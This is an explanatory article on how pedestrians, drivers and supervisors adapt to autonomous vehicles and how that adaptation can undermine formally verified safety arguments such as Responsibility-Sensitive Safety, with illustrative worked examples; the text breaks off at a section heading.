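# How people adapt to autonomous systems, and what that does to verified safety arguments

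## What does a safety proof assume about people, and why would people change?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts for long stretches without a person directing each action. On the road, these range from partially automated cars, which steer and control speed while a driver must keep watching, to robotaxis, which carry passengers with no driver on board. Engineers try to show before release that these machines are acceptably safe. Some do this partly through formal verification, in which they write a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings and prove that certain events, such as the vehicle driving into someone, cannot happen within the model.

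The surroundings include drivers who pull in ahead of the vehicle, pedestrians who step off the curb, and, in some designs, a supervisor ready to take the controls. The model has to assume something about what all of them will do. But people watch how the machine responds, and over months or years they may come to act differently around it. The problem therefore draws on both the logic of verified systems and the study of how road users react to safety measures, two fields that developed mostly apart.

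### A proof with an "if" in it

Computer scientists have a standard method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, for proving things about a machine whose surroundings they do not control. The engineer writes down an environment assumption, A, which is a statement about the world outside the system that the proof takes as given. She then states a guarantee, G, about what the system will do, and proves that if A holds, then G holds.

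More precisely, let E be the set of all the ways the surroundings could behave over time, and let A be the subset of E that the engineer assumes. The proof shows that for every behavior e in A, the system running alongside e satisfies G. It doesn't show whether the system satisfies G for behaviors outside A.

Suppose A is "no pedestrian enters the road less than 20 meters ahead of the vehicle while it travels at 30 km/h", and G is "the vehicle stops before it reaches the pedestrian". One morning a pedestrian steps out at 8 meters. The theorem "if A, then G" is still true, because a conditional is true when its "if" part is false, and its proof is still valid. The vehicle may stop in time if the road is dry and the brakes are good, but nobody has proved that it will. Since A is false on this street, the theorem is no longer evidence that the vehicle will stop in time there.

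Every proof about a vehicle in traffic has to exclude some things that people are physically able to do, so choosing the assumption A means judging what they will in fact do. If an engineer assumes nothing about pedestrians, someone may always appear one meter ahead, and no vehicle that moves at a useful speed can satisfy G. Assuming a great deal makes the proof easy, but then it doesn't apply to any real street.

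### Where the assumption sits in a safety case

A proof is usually one part of a larger document, the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in the main industry standards. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for one stated application and environment. That wording comes from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56.

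A expresses the restriction to a stated environment. The theorem supports the step "if A, then G", so establishing G also requires evidence for A, such as recordings of how much room pedestrians leave or measurements of how fast supervisors react. This evidence can become outdated even though a correct proof stays correct, because it comes from particular people in a particular year, quite possibly before any of them had encountered the machine.

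Engineers already limit the environment a system must handle by defining an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which they intend the system to function. Koopman and Widen point out that in older systems a human operator often kept the machine inside those conditions, as when a pilot decides not to fly into extreme weather. They argue that an autonomous vehicle must do this for itself, by not starting a trip outside its domain and by responding safely when an unforeseen event pushes it out. A vehicle could plausibly do this for snow, but it is harder to see how it could detect that a district's pedestrians leave less room than they did last year, since each crossing may look ordinary.

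Koopman and Widen describe an industry practice in which manufacturers presume a vehicle safe once it enters series production, and attribute any safety defect found later to faulty development or manufacturing. This practice doesn't account well for an assumption that was true at release but false two years later, because the developers may have measured correctly and built what they designed.

### Three kinds of assumption about people

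Some assumptions limit what a person may do, such as the assumption that a driver who pulls in ahead of another car does not immediately brake hard. Such an assumption can enter a proof directly as part of A, and a single driver who does brake hard makes it false on that occasion.

Other assumptions are about how often people do something. For example, a developer may rely on pedestrians rarely crossing against a red light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone crosses on red in front of the vehicle once every 1,000 kilometers, and that the vehicle fails to avoid a collision in one of every 100,000 such crossings. The expected rate is then one collision per 100 million kilometers, and it rises or falls in proportion to how often people cross on red. A single crossing doesn't disprove the assumption, so developers have to count crossings over time to test it. Car makers already use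 this kind of input. Under ISO 26262, the general safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avert the harm).

Controllability leads to the remaining kind of assumption, about what a supervisor will do when called on. A safety argument might assume, for example, that a driver who is reading a message will have eyes on the road and hands on the wheel within ten seconds of an alarm. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance for people who write safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf cite research in which a buffer of eight to ten seconds was enough for a comfortable takeover. They also urge developers to ask whether people can do what the design requires. For example, Tesla's Autopilot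 needs a driver who stays vigilant while the car does most of the driving, and they ask whether one can reasonably expect this of an average driver. In their reading of crash analyses, failures that investigators typically attribute to human error may start with a wrong design assumption.

An assumption can be wrong from the first day because the developers misjudged people. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that a vehicle's model of driver behavior is likely to go out of date as drivers get used to the automation. In that case, the developers may have judged drivers correctly at first, but the drivers' behavior later changed.

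### Behavioral adaptation

Road-safety researchers call such movement behavioral adaptation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the definition on which most later work builds in 1990. Vissers, van der Kint and colleagues (2016) explain in *Safe interaction between cyclists, pedestrians and automated vehicles* that the term covers any behavior that may appear after a change to the system of roads, vehicles and users, and that was not intended by whoever made the change. They add that the process is generally not very conscious and that its effect is difficult to prove.

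The definition depends on what the designers intended, so the new behavior need not be dangerous. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes that strictly it includes changes for the better, although researchers mostly study the harmful ones. This breadth is useful for a safety proof because a change that looks harmless can also take people outside A. If the model assumes that pedestrians who start to cross keep walking, a nervous pedestrian who stops halfway to let the robotaxi go breaks that assumption. Conversely, people may become less careful in ways the proof already allows for.

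People do not adapt to every change, and several researchers have tried to state when they will. *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* says that drivers adapt when they believe the system improves safety and see an advantage in behaving differently. Vrolix describes a longer list of conditions from James Hedlund, an American injury-prevention researcher. According to Hedlund, road users are unlikely to compensate for a measure if they do not easily notice it, if it does not affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change, or if somebody tightly controls their behavior. Drivers have a good deal of freedom from such control, since the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously, but pedestrians probably have more.

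The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik, adapting earlier work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen, offered six hypotheses (also in Vrolix), two of which bear closely on automated vehicles. He expects people to adapt more to measures that make a crash less likely, such as antilock brakes, than to measures that make it less harmful, such as airbags. One reason may be that drivers can feel the brakes work on an ordinary trip but get no such feedback from an airbag. He also expects more adaptation where people had already adapted to the hazard that the measure removes. Someone who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up once it is wider. By the same reasoning, pedestrians who now wait at the curb because human drivers might not yield may stop waiting once automated vehicles reliably do.

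These conditions are largely about what a person can notice and what they can gain. The four mechanisms below differ in both, and in which assumptions they put at risk.

### Risk compensation, from Peltzman to Wilde

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. Hedlund, who surveyed the subject in a memorial lecture, says people "use up" the added safety. The idea is older than the term, and Vrolix quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. They thought a driver keeps a constant ratio between the clear road ahead and the shortest distance in which the car can stop. If better brakes shortened the stopping distance by a third, the driver would soon learn this and let the clear road shrink by a third too.

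The economist Sam Peltzman modeled the idea formally in 1975, when he studied the safety equipment that American regulators had begun to require in cars. The drivers in his model are fully rational. They want safety, but they also want what he called driving intensity, meaning more speed, more thrills or less care, and the two conflict. If x is the intensity a driver chooses and p is the risk of death per unit of intensity, the driver's total risk is r = p × x. A safety device lowers p. An engineer who forecasts the benefit holds x fixed and expects r to fall in the same proportion as p. But Peltzman argued that p works like a price, and people normally buy more of something when its price falls. So x rises, and the driver's risk is higher than the engineer forecast.

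Suppose, as Vrolix does, that a device cuts the risk of injury by 25 percent for a given way of driving, and apply the same cut to p. If drivers respond by raising intensity 10 percent, the total risk is 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825 of what it was, a fall of 17.5 percent. Intensity would have to rise by a third to cancel the whole benefit. The model does not determine how much drivers will respond, and it does not imply that they end up in more danger than before; in most versions they keep part of the gain. But the device lowers p only for the people inside the car, while the higher speed also endangers pedestrians and cyclists.

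Peltzman's theory has held up better than his statistics. Interviewed for *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic idea of an offsetting response but dispute its size in specific cases. Trials of earlier safety devices provide evidence about that size. The theory requires only that people notice the protection and can gain something, such as time, by taking more risk.

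Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made a much stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. As he describes it in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), each person has a target level of risk, the amount they will accept in exchange for the benefits of getting about as they like. People compare the risk they perceive with this target and adjust their behavior to close any gap. Their combined actions produce the accident rate. The survivors learn of that rate, sometimes after a delay, and adjust again.

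Wilde compares the process to a thermostat. Opening a window cools the room until the heating brings it back to the set temperature. An insensitive thermometer makes the temperature swing more widely but does not change its average. Only a new setting, or a thermometer that always reads too high or too low, changes the average permanently. On this view, better cars, roads and skills can lower the long-run accident rate per hour on the road only if they also change how much risk people want. In the notation above, drivers always raise x until p × x is back at the target, so the offset is complete.

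Critics doubt that anyone can test this theory. *Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) summarizes Elvik's objection that the theory's defenders can say the target stayed the same if a safety measure leaves the number of accidents unchanged, and that it must have moved if accidents fall. Vrolix adds that Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their targets or how a researcher could measure them. Unless somebody can measure the target independently of the accidents, the strong form of the theory seems to fit any result.

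A safety argument can fail even if Wilde is wrong. He and his critics disagree about the total harm from everything people do on the road, but a proof depends on particular acts. A city could have fewer deaths than before and still have pedestrians who step out when a car is 8 meters away, where they used to allow 20.

### Learning what the machine does

Risk compensation is easy to confuse with simply learning how the machine behaves. According to Vissers and colleagues, road users base their expectations of one another on the traffic rules, the design of the road, what the other party is doing and their own experience of similar situations. A vehicle programmed to yield will do so repeatedly, even to people who do not have the right of way, and pedestrians who see this often enough will come to expect it.

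Pedestrians can start crossing with shorter gaps without wanting or accepting more risk. If the vehicle really does stop, crossing in front of it with a shorter gap may be no more dangerous than crossing in front of a human driver with a longer one. In a model by the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, which Vrolix describes, traffic becomes less safe when people's feeling of safety grows by more than their actual safety. That doesn't happen when pedestrians learn accurately how the vehicle behaves. But if the developers based the proof's value for the shortest accepted gap on people crossing in front of human drivers, that value becomes wrong once pedestrians correctly learn that they can cross with shorter gaps in front of the vehicle.

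Noticing enough to adapt is quite demanding, because a person has to tell an automated vehicle from an ordinary one and see it respond the same way often enough to form a rule. The gain from adapting can be as small as not having to wait, or not having to look so carefully.

People may also apply accurate beliefs to cases where they are false. Vissers and colleagues worry most about the years in which automated, partly automated and manually driven vehicles share the road, because a pedestrian who has come to rely on automated vehicles may step out in front of a manually driven one. Physics limits how hard even a fully automated vehicle can brake. People may also hold on to beliefs that are no longer true. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants classified ships with an automated aid, doing one task at a time. The paper suggests that busier operators might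 stop tracking the aid's performance and fall back on their earlier judgment of it. If pedestrians do something similar, they could keep acting on what they learned about a vehicle's old software after an update changes how it yields.

### Exploitation

People exploit the vehicle when they step out in order to make it yield, rather than just not bothering to wait because they have learned that it will. Bloomfield and colleagues list this "abuse" of cautious vehicles separately from risk compensation, and expect it especially from other road users, including drivers of conventional cars.

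A simple inequality shows why a cautious vehicle encourages people to go first. Let g be what a person gains by going first, L the loss if the vehicle hits them, and p the chance that it fails to give way. Going first is worthwhile when g is greater than p × L. With human drivers, L is so large that even a small p makes it sensible to wait when going first would save only a few seconds. If a vehicle reliably gives way, p is close to zero, and saving a few seconds is enough reason to go first.

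In 2016, Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyze how pedestrians and automated cars would interact. As Vissers and colleagues summarize it, he concluded that pedestrians and cyclists would no longer benefit from being cautious. In his analysis, this made automated vehicles travel very slowly through cities but did not lead to more injuries. Vissers and colleagues are more worried, because they think people might also suddenly enter the road just in front of a vehicle to see what it does.

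An exploiter needs to recognize the vehicle as automated and know that a particular move will make it give way. The exploiter gains time or priority that the passengers inside lose. This motive creates a problem for a safety proof that ordinary learning does not. People who merely learn may drift toward shorter gaps, but exploiters have a reason to look for the shortest gap at which the vehicle still brakes, so an encounter that the developers treated as a rare extreme could become somebody's habit.

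### Automation complacency

The remaining mechanism is automation complacency, in which a supervisor monitors automation less as it proves reliable. Researchers often define complacency more narrowly. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire for it, most definitions have three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and as a result performs badly when something goes wrong. The broader definition suits a safety argument better, because an argument that assumes a supervisor looks up every few seconds has a false assumption once the supervisor stops doing so, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

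To become complacent, a supervisor has to notice only that the system keeps working. Checking it less frees attention for something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and the review concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. From the supervisor's point of view, this is hardly foolish, because after a thousand checks that found nothing, the next one seems less useful than reading a message on the phone. A person can reason this way without feeling better protected or wanting anything from the machine, so it helps to distinguish complacency from risk compensation and exploitation.

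Bloomfield and colleagues trace this process in safety drivers, the employees who sit in test vehicles ready to intervene. If the vehicle is fairly safe, a safety driver seldom has to act. Vigilance drops, because people are poorly equipped for continuous monitoring. A sign of danger starts to look like a probable false alarm, and a driver who does step in may have lost track of the situation. Bloomfield and colleagues also describe how the assumption that the driver will catch faults can weaken even if the driver stays just as attentive. Engineers correct the faults that drivers report, and drivers report the faults they can easily see, so the faults that remain are increasingly the ones drivers are least able to catch.

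## How can a change in behavior undo a correct proof?

All of these mechanisms change what people do near the machine. Whether that matters for safety depends on what the proof assumes. For example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

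Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) promises only that an automated car will not cause a crash. It cannot promise that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it. RSS takes its standard of conduct from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. Drivers cannot allow for the worst that everybody else might do, so they make reasonable assumptions about one another, which RSS expresses as numbers.

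### The distance rule

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes hard and the follower needs a moment to respond, perhaps while still speeding up. If v is the follower's speed and u the leader's, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers during its response time, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term is the leader's stopping distance, which counts in the follower's favor because the leader also moves forward while it brakes.

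Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h). With the values in the table below, the required gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 − 14.06, or about 15.0 m. In the last column, one value changes at a time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Required gap after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | the follower's response time | 0.5 s | 26.0 m at 1.0 s |
| a | the follower's greatest acceleration during that time | 2 m/s² | 16.5 m at 3 m/s² |
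| b | the least braking the follower then applies | 6 m/s² | 19.3 m at 5 m/s² |
| B | the leader's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 17.8 m at 10 m/s² |

The response time, ρ, has the largest effect here. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) applies this to a car that can let a remote computer plan its trajectory, meaning its exact movements along a path the car has already chosen. The wireless link lengthens ρ, so the car uses the remote computer only while its gaps are large enough for the slower response.

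Once the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous under RSS, and the follower must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that this works is an induction over time. The follower starts from a safe gap. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the follower still has just enough room to stop, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined d that way. The proper response then keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped, and the argument starts over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to formalize the rule for cars in line and prove that no collision occurs, so there is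 little reason to doubt the mathematics.

Three of the four parameters describe the automated car itself, so its engineers can test them, but B is the hardest that the driver ahead is assumed to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that if the leader brakes harder than B, the argument no longer holds and there might be an accident. The follower cannot know how hard the leader can brake, so someone has to choose a value for B. A higher value covers more real drivers but makes the automated car drive more defensively. With no limit on B, the follower has to treat every car ahead as already stationary, which in this example means a gap of 29.1 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would like regulators to set the value, since it amounts to a rule about what drivers may expect of each other.

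### When another driver takes the gap

So far the follower has always started from a safe gap. A cut-in can take that gap away in a second or two.

RSS deals with this by treating sideways distance separately. Two cars in neighboring lanes can safely drive side by side as long as there is enough room between them. If one moves over too far, its sideways movement creates the danger, so the proper response is for that car to stop moving over. The other car must not steer toward it.

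Some drivers will keep coming anyway. The automated car must then brake or steer to avoid a collision, if it can do so without causing another accident. But it plans this action by predicting that the other car will keep its current acceleration, and the rules don't guarantee that a suitable action exists. The safety guarantee is therefore weaker. If the car that has just cut in brakes hard, the automated car may hit it, and under RSS the other driver is responsible.

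European-style vehicle approval makes a similar distinction. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. At 54 km/h it must keep about 23 m behind the vehicle in front, somewhat more than RSS requires in the example, and it must avoid hitting that vehicle even if the vehicle brakes with full force. This last requirement does not apply if the vehicle ahead cut in and left less than the minimum distance.

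A separate clause covers the cut-in itself. The system must avoid a collision if three conditions hold:

- The other car is slower and keeps a steady speed.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it intrudes into the lane.
- The time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed w, is more than w / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The formula describes a car that reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it gives 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m.

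If a driver pulls in 10 m ahead at the same speed and then brakes hard, neither of the specific duties to avoid a collision applies. The full-braking duty has lapsed because the cut-in left too small a gap, and the cut-in clause doesn't cover a car that changes its speed. The system must still meet its general duties to reduce the risk as far as it can and to avoid the crash if it safely can.

In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) use simulations to show how much depends on the size of the gap. They took 362 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, with no crashes or near-crashes among them. They replayed each one with ten starting headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, and tested four driver models, including one built on RSS. All four crashed in a substantial number of cases, some of them when the car cutting in hit the automated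 car from the side. The headways were artificial, so this isn't evidence that drivers cut in that closely, but it does suggest that if they did, following RSS would not protect a car from many of the crashes.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Both the regulation and RSS rely on an idea of what other people can reasonably be expected to do. Standard 2846-2022, from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to make that idea more precise. An overview of the draft by IEEE (2022) defines behavior as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

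For each of several common situations, the draft lists the quantities for which a developer must assume a limit. When the automated car follows another vehicle, the list contains only the leader's braking, which is B in the formula above. For people crossing the road, it includes their speed. The draft writes these limits as symbols without giving numbers, and the choice of numbers can matter a great deal. In the studies of pedestrian speed that the overview collects, people at crosswalks average between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s. But one source has a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s, and another has a runner at 12.4 m/s, which is so fast that a car allowing for it at every curb would hardly move.

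Because the definition refers to a rate of occurrence, what counts as foreseeable can change when people's behavior changes. An act that was too rare to count at launch may be common enough to count two years later, even if the car hasn't changed.

A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating the numbers. According to IEEE (2024), it also covers updating them "across the temporal evolution of a scenario". This seems to mean updating them during a single encounter, which is different from noticing that a city's drivers have changed their habits.

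### A worked case

Return to the two cars at 15 m/s, with a required gap of 15.0 m. Suppose that at first other drivers cut in below that gap twice per 1,000 km. Suppose also that after one in a million of these cut-ins, the other driver brakes hard before the automated car has restored its gap, and that this always ends in a crash. (All of these rates are invented.) The expected number of crashes per kilometer is

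2/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 per billion.

Drivers then learn that the car drops back whenever someone pulls in, and close cut-ins rise to 6 per 1,000 km. The expected crash rate rises to 6 per billion km.

The number of crashes has tripled, even though the proof is still correct. No lead car has braked harder than 8 m/s², and the automated car has always responded within half a second. A car that starts from a safe gap and responds properly still will not hit the car in front. The guarantee that the automated car will not cause a crash has also held, because in every case another driver moved into the gap.

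This could easily matter to a safety case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that society might accept one death per billion hours of automated driving. At 54 km/h, 2 crashes per billion kilometers is about one crash every 9 million hours. If one such crash in 200 killed somebody (another invented figure), there would be 0.54 deaths per billion hours, about half the accepted rate. After the change there would be 1.6, which is above it.

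The example is too pessimistic in one way, because the 15.0 m allows for a follower that speeds up during its response time. A follower that held its speed would need only 12.2 m, so it would stop in time after some of these cut-ins. But the one-in-a-million chance may not stay fixed. The United Nations regulation requires the car to restore its following distance without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. If a cut-in leaves 8 m and the car slows by 1 m/s to recover the other 7, it stays closer than 15.0 m for about seven seconds. Drivers who cut in late to reach an exit may also be more likely to brake in those seconds. A real safety case would need measurements of cut-in gaps and of what drivers do next.

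### Three routes to failure

The worked case is one of three ways in which adaptation can defeat a safety argument like this.

A change in behavior undoes a correct proof most directly when people break a limit the proof relies on. Suppose drivers come to trust that the car behind them will always keep its distance, so they brake later and harder, at 10 m/s² where they used to stay below 8. The required gap is then 17.8 m, and a car that keeps 15.0 m is up to 2.8 m short. The same kind of failure occurs when a pedestrian steps out at 8 meters and the model assumes 20. A developer can guard against it by setting the limit near what is physically possible. According to the IEEE overview, a German regulation does roughly this by letting developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In this example, the extra safety requires less than 3 m of additional road. For pedestrians,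 the same approach requires a much larger margin, because what they can physically do differs so much from what they usually do.

Alternatively, all the limits may hold while dangerous encounters become more frequent, as in the worked case. This is harder to notice because the developers knew about each kind of cut-in and may well have tested it. As with pedestrians who cross on red, only a count over many kilometers would show the change.

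Designers may also relax a guarantee that holds, because the car is safe but can't make progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to be useful as well as sound, because a car that drives too defensively confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. If people keep moving into the space in front of the car, its designers will be under pressure to shrink that space. They might lower B from 8 to 6 m/s², which cuts the required gap from 15.0 to 10.3 m. The proof is still correct, but it now assumes that no car in front brakes harder than 6 m/s², and more real drivers will break that assumption.

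The cut-ins in the worked case are far too rare to have this effect. Each might push the car back by one gap and one car's length, about 20 m, delaying it by 1.3 seconds. The effect is more plausible on a street where pedestrians step out every few meters. This route also rests on reasoning about incentives, not on a documented case of designers giving in.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-CASE* that RSS limits strict enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt, while limits that suit asphalt are unsafe on ice. Their system sets the limits based on the road surface and visibility in camera images. But snow is much easier to detect in a camera image than an increase in local drivers' boldness.

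### Evidence gathered under the old policy

The developers probably took their numbers for other people's behavior from recordings of traffic in which humans drove nearly every car. Let π be a driving policy, the rules by which the car chooses its actions, and let B(π) be the set of things people do around the car once they are used to π. The safety argument requires B(π) to lie inside the environment assumption A. The recordings show at most that B(π₀) lies inside A, where π₀ is ordinary human driving. The proof doesn't connect B(π₀) to B(π) unless the model describes how people respond to π.

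Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas objected to using economic relationships estimated from past data to forecast the effects of a new policy. Firms and households base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change those relationships. For example, unemployment might have fallen in the past when inflation rose. If a government then keeps inflation high on purpose, workers and employers will come to expect it, and the effect on unemployment may disappear.

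Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a related point about simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. The developers then switch to a new policy which, once in a hundred million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may well not model this confusion, because the old policy never caused it, so its predictions for the new policy could be wrong. They use this to argue that developers should rely on a formal model instead of simulated mileage. But the argument also applies to the formal model's parameters if they come from observing how people behave around a different policy.

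*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a general framework for this in machine learning. It studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper writes θ for the settings of the model in use and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people respond to that model. This distribution depends on θ, whereas ordinary machine learning treats it as fixed.

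### When updating reaches a stable point

The obvious remedy is for the developers to release the car, record how people behave around it, refit its settings to the new data, and repeat the process. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization, and ask whether the settings eventually stop changing.

Repeated refitting settles if it reaches a stable point. Settings θ* are stable if they are the best fit to D(θ*), the data they produce. A developer who refits at a stable point gets the same settings back.

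An invented example shows how this can go well. Let θ be the typical cut-in gap, in meters, that the developers tune the car for. A car tuned for closer cut-ins makes room earlier and more smoothly, so cutting in becomes easier and drivers do it at shorter gaps. Suppose drivers respond with a typical gap of 6 + 0.5θ. The developers start at 20 m, taken from traffic among human drivers, and measure 16 m after release. They retune to 16 and measure 14, and further rounds of retuning give 13 and then 12.5. The settings approach 12 m, which is stable because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12.

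Now suppose drivers respond more strongly, with a typical gap of 1.5θ − 8. There is still a stable point at 16 m. But if the developers start at 15 m, they will measure 14.5, then 13.8, 12.6, 10.9, 8.4 and 4.6, until there is no gap left. Each update responds correctly to the latest data but moves the car further from the stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updates are certain to converge to a stable point under a condition that a later survey, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), gives as ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of people's behavior, meaning how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings. The loss measures how badly the settings fit the data. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, so a large γ means that one setting fits the data clearly better than others. β measures how strongly a change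 in the data can alter the slope of the loss. If the condition holds, there is exactly one stable point, and each update multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1 in the example, and ε is the slope of the drivers' response. The distance to the stable point then halves with each update when ε is 0.5 and grows by half when ε is 1.5.

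The claim that a stable point exists is older and much weaker. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves because people act on them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. The second version of the example meets this condition, but updating does not lead to the stable point.

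Applying the convergence theorem to traffic requires care, because developers do not know ε before release and can't determine it from data from a single policy. The theorem also concerns average loss, whereas a proof like the one for RSS often depends on extremes. For example, the typical cut-in gap could settle at 12 m while the smallest in ten thousand keeps shrinking.

A stable point is also not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the optimal point, which has the lowest loss once people have responded. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected at a stable point never contradict the settings. In the first version of the example, drivers might have kept longer gaps if the car had made less room for them. Measurements taken at 12 m would not show this, because they record only how drivers respond to the car's current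 behavior.

Finally, the basic theory assumes that the same settings always produce the same data, however long they have been in use. But people take time to learn, and they remember earlier settings. If drivers need a year to get used to new settings and the developers change them every month, each change will be based on data from drivers who are still reacting to earlier ones.

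## Do pedestrians take advantage of vehicles that always yield?

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to predict that pedestrians will no longer benefit from being cautious once vehicles reliably yield. This prediction is clear enough to test, but theory alone cannot tell developers how strongly people will respond to a driving policy. The paper first appeared online in October 2016, before anyone could watch pedestrians interact with driverless taxis in large numbers.

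### The crosswalk game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the players are a pedestrian and a car. Each does best by going first while the other waits, and a collision is the worst outcome for both, though far worse for the pedestrian. The table gives invented payoffs, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second. One unit is the loss from having to wait.

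| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −10,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The pedestrian does best to wait if the car is sure to keep going, and the car does best to give way if the pedestrian is sure to cross. Both outcomes are stable because neither side gains by changing only its own choice, and the payoffs don't determine which outcome occurs.

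Pedestrians know that drivers don't want to run them over. According to *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, in which Millard-Ball's university, UC Santa Cruz, summarizes the paper, they are deterred by the chance that a driver is distracted, drunk or a sociopath. With these payoffs, the earlier inequality for exploitation implies that crossing is worthwhile only if p, the chance that the car fails to stop for someone who has stepped out, is below 1 in 10,000. If one driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, pedestrians should wait.

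For a vehicle that always stops, p is zero, and the vehicle cannot return to the outcome in which it goes first, because nobody believes that it would keep going. Millard-Ball remarks in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a short essay on the paper, that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who will not swerve under any circumstances, which an automated vehicle cannot do. He expects a ride in one to resemble a drive along a road full of small children with no adults watching them.

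Millard-Ball says that pedestrians can cross with impunity only if sight lines and speeds leave the vehicle enough distance to brake. He is also describing a city where automated vehicles dominate. He thinks the outcome depends on planners, who could fence off the roadway and enforce jaywalking laws, or could give more streets to pedestrians.

Whether pedestrians can recognize an automated vehicle matters a great deal in mixed traffic. If they cannot, and a share q of the cars is automated, the chance that the next car fails to stop is (1 − q) / 1,000. That chance falls below 1 in 10,000 only when more than 90 percent of cars are automated. If pedestrians can recognize automated vehicles, they can start stepping out in front of the first one.

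How much behavior can change also depends on what pedestrians do now, because people who already cross in front of human drivers have less to gain from a vehicle that always yields. Millard-Ball writes that on most streets pedestrians invariably yield to cars, even when they have the right of way. But *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) reviews studies of unmarked crossing points in which 60 to 65 percent of pedestrians did not wait for approaching vehicles to pass.

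The prediction is that people will cross more boldly in front of automated vehicles than in front of other cars, and will become bolder as they learn how the vehicles behave. The Register (2016), in its report on the paper, says that pedestrians who do not already know that the vehicles will yield will learn this by encountering them.

### Surveys and virtual streets

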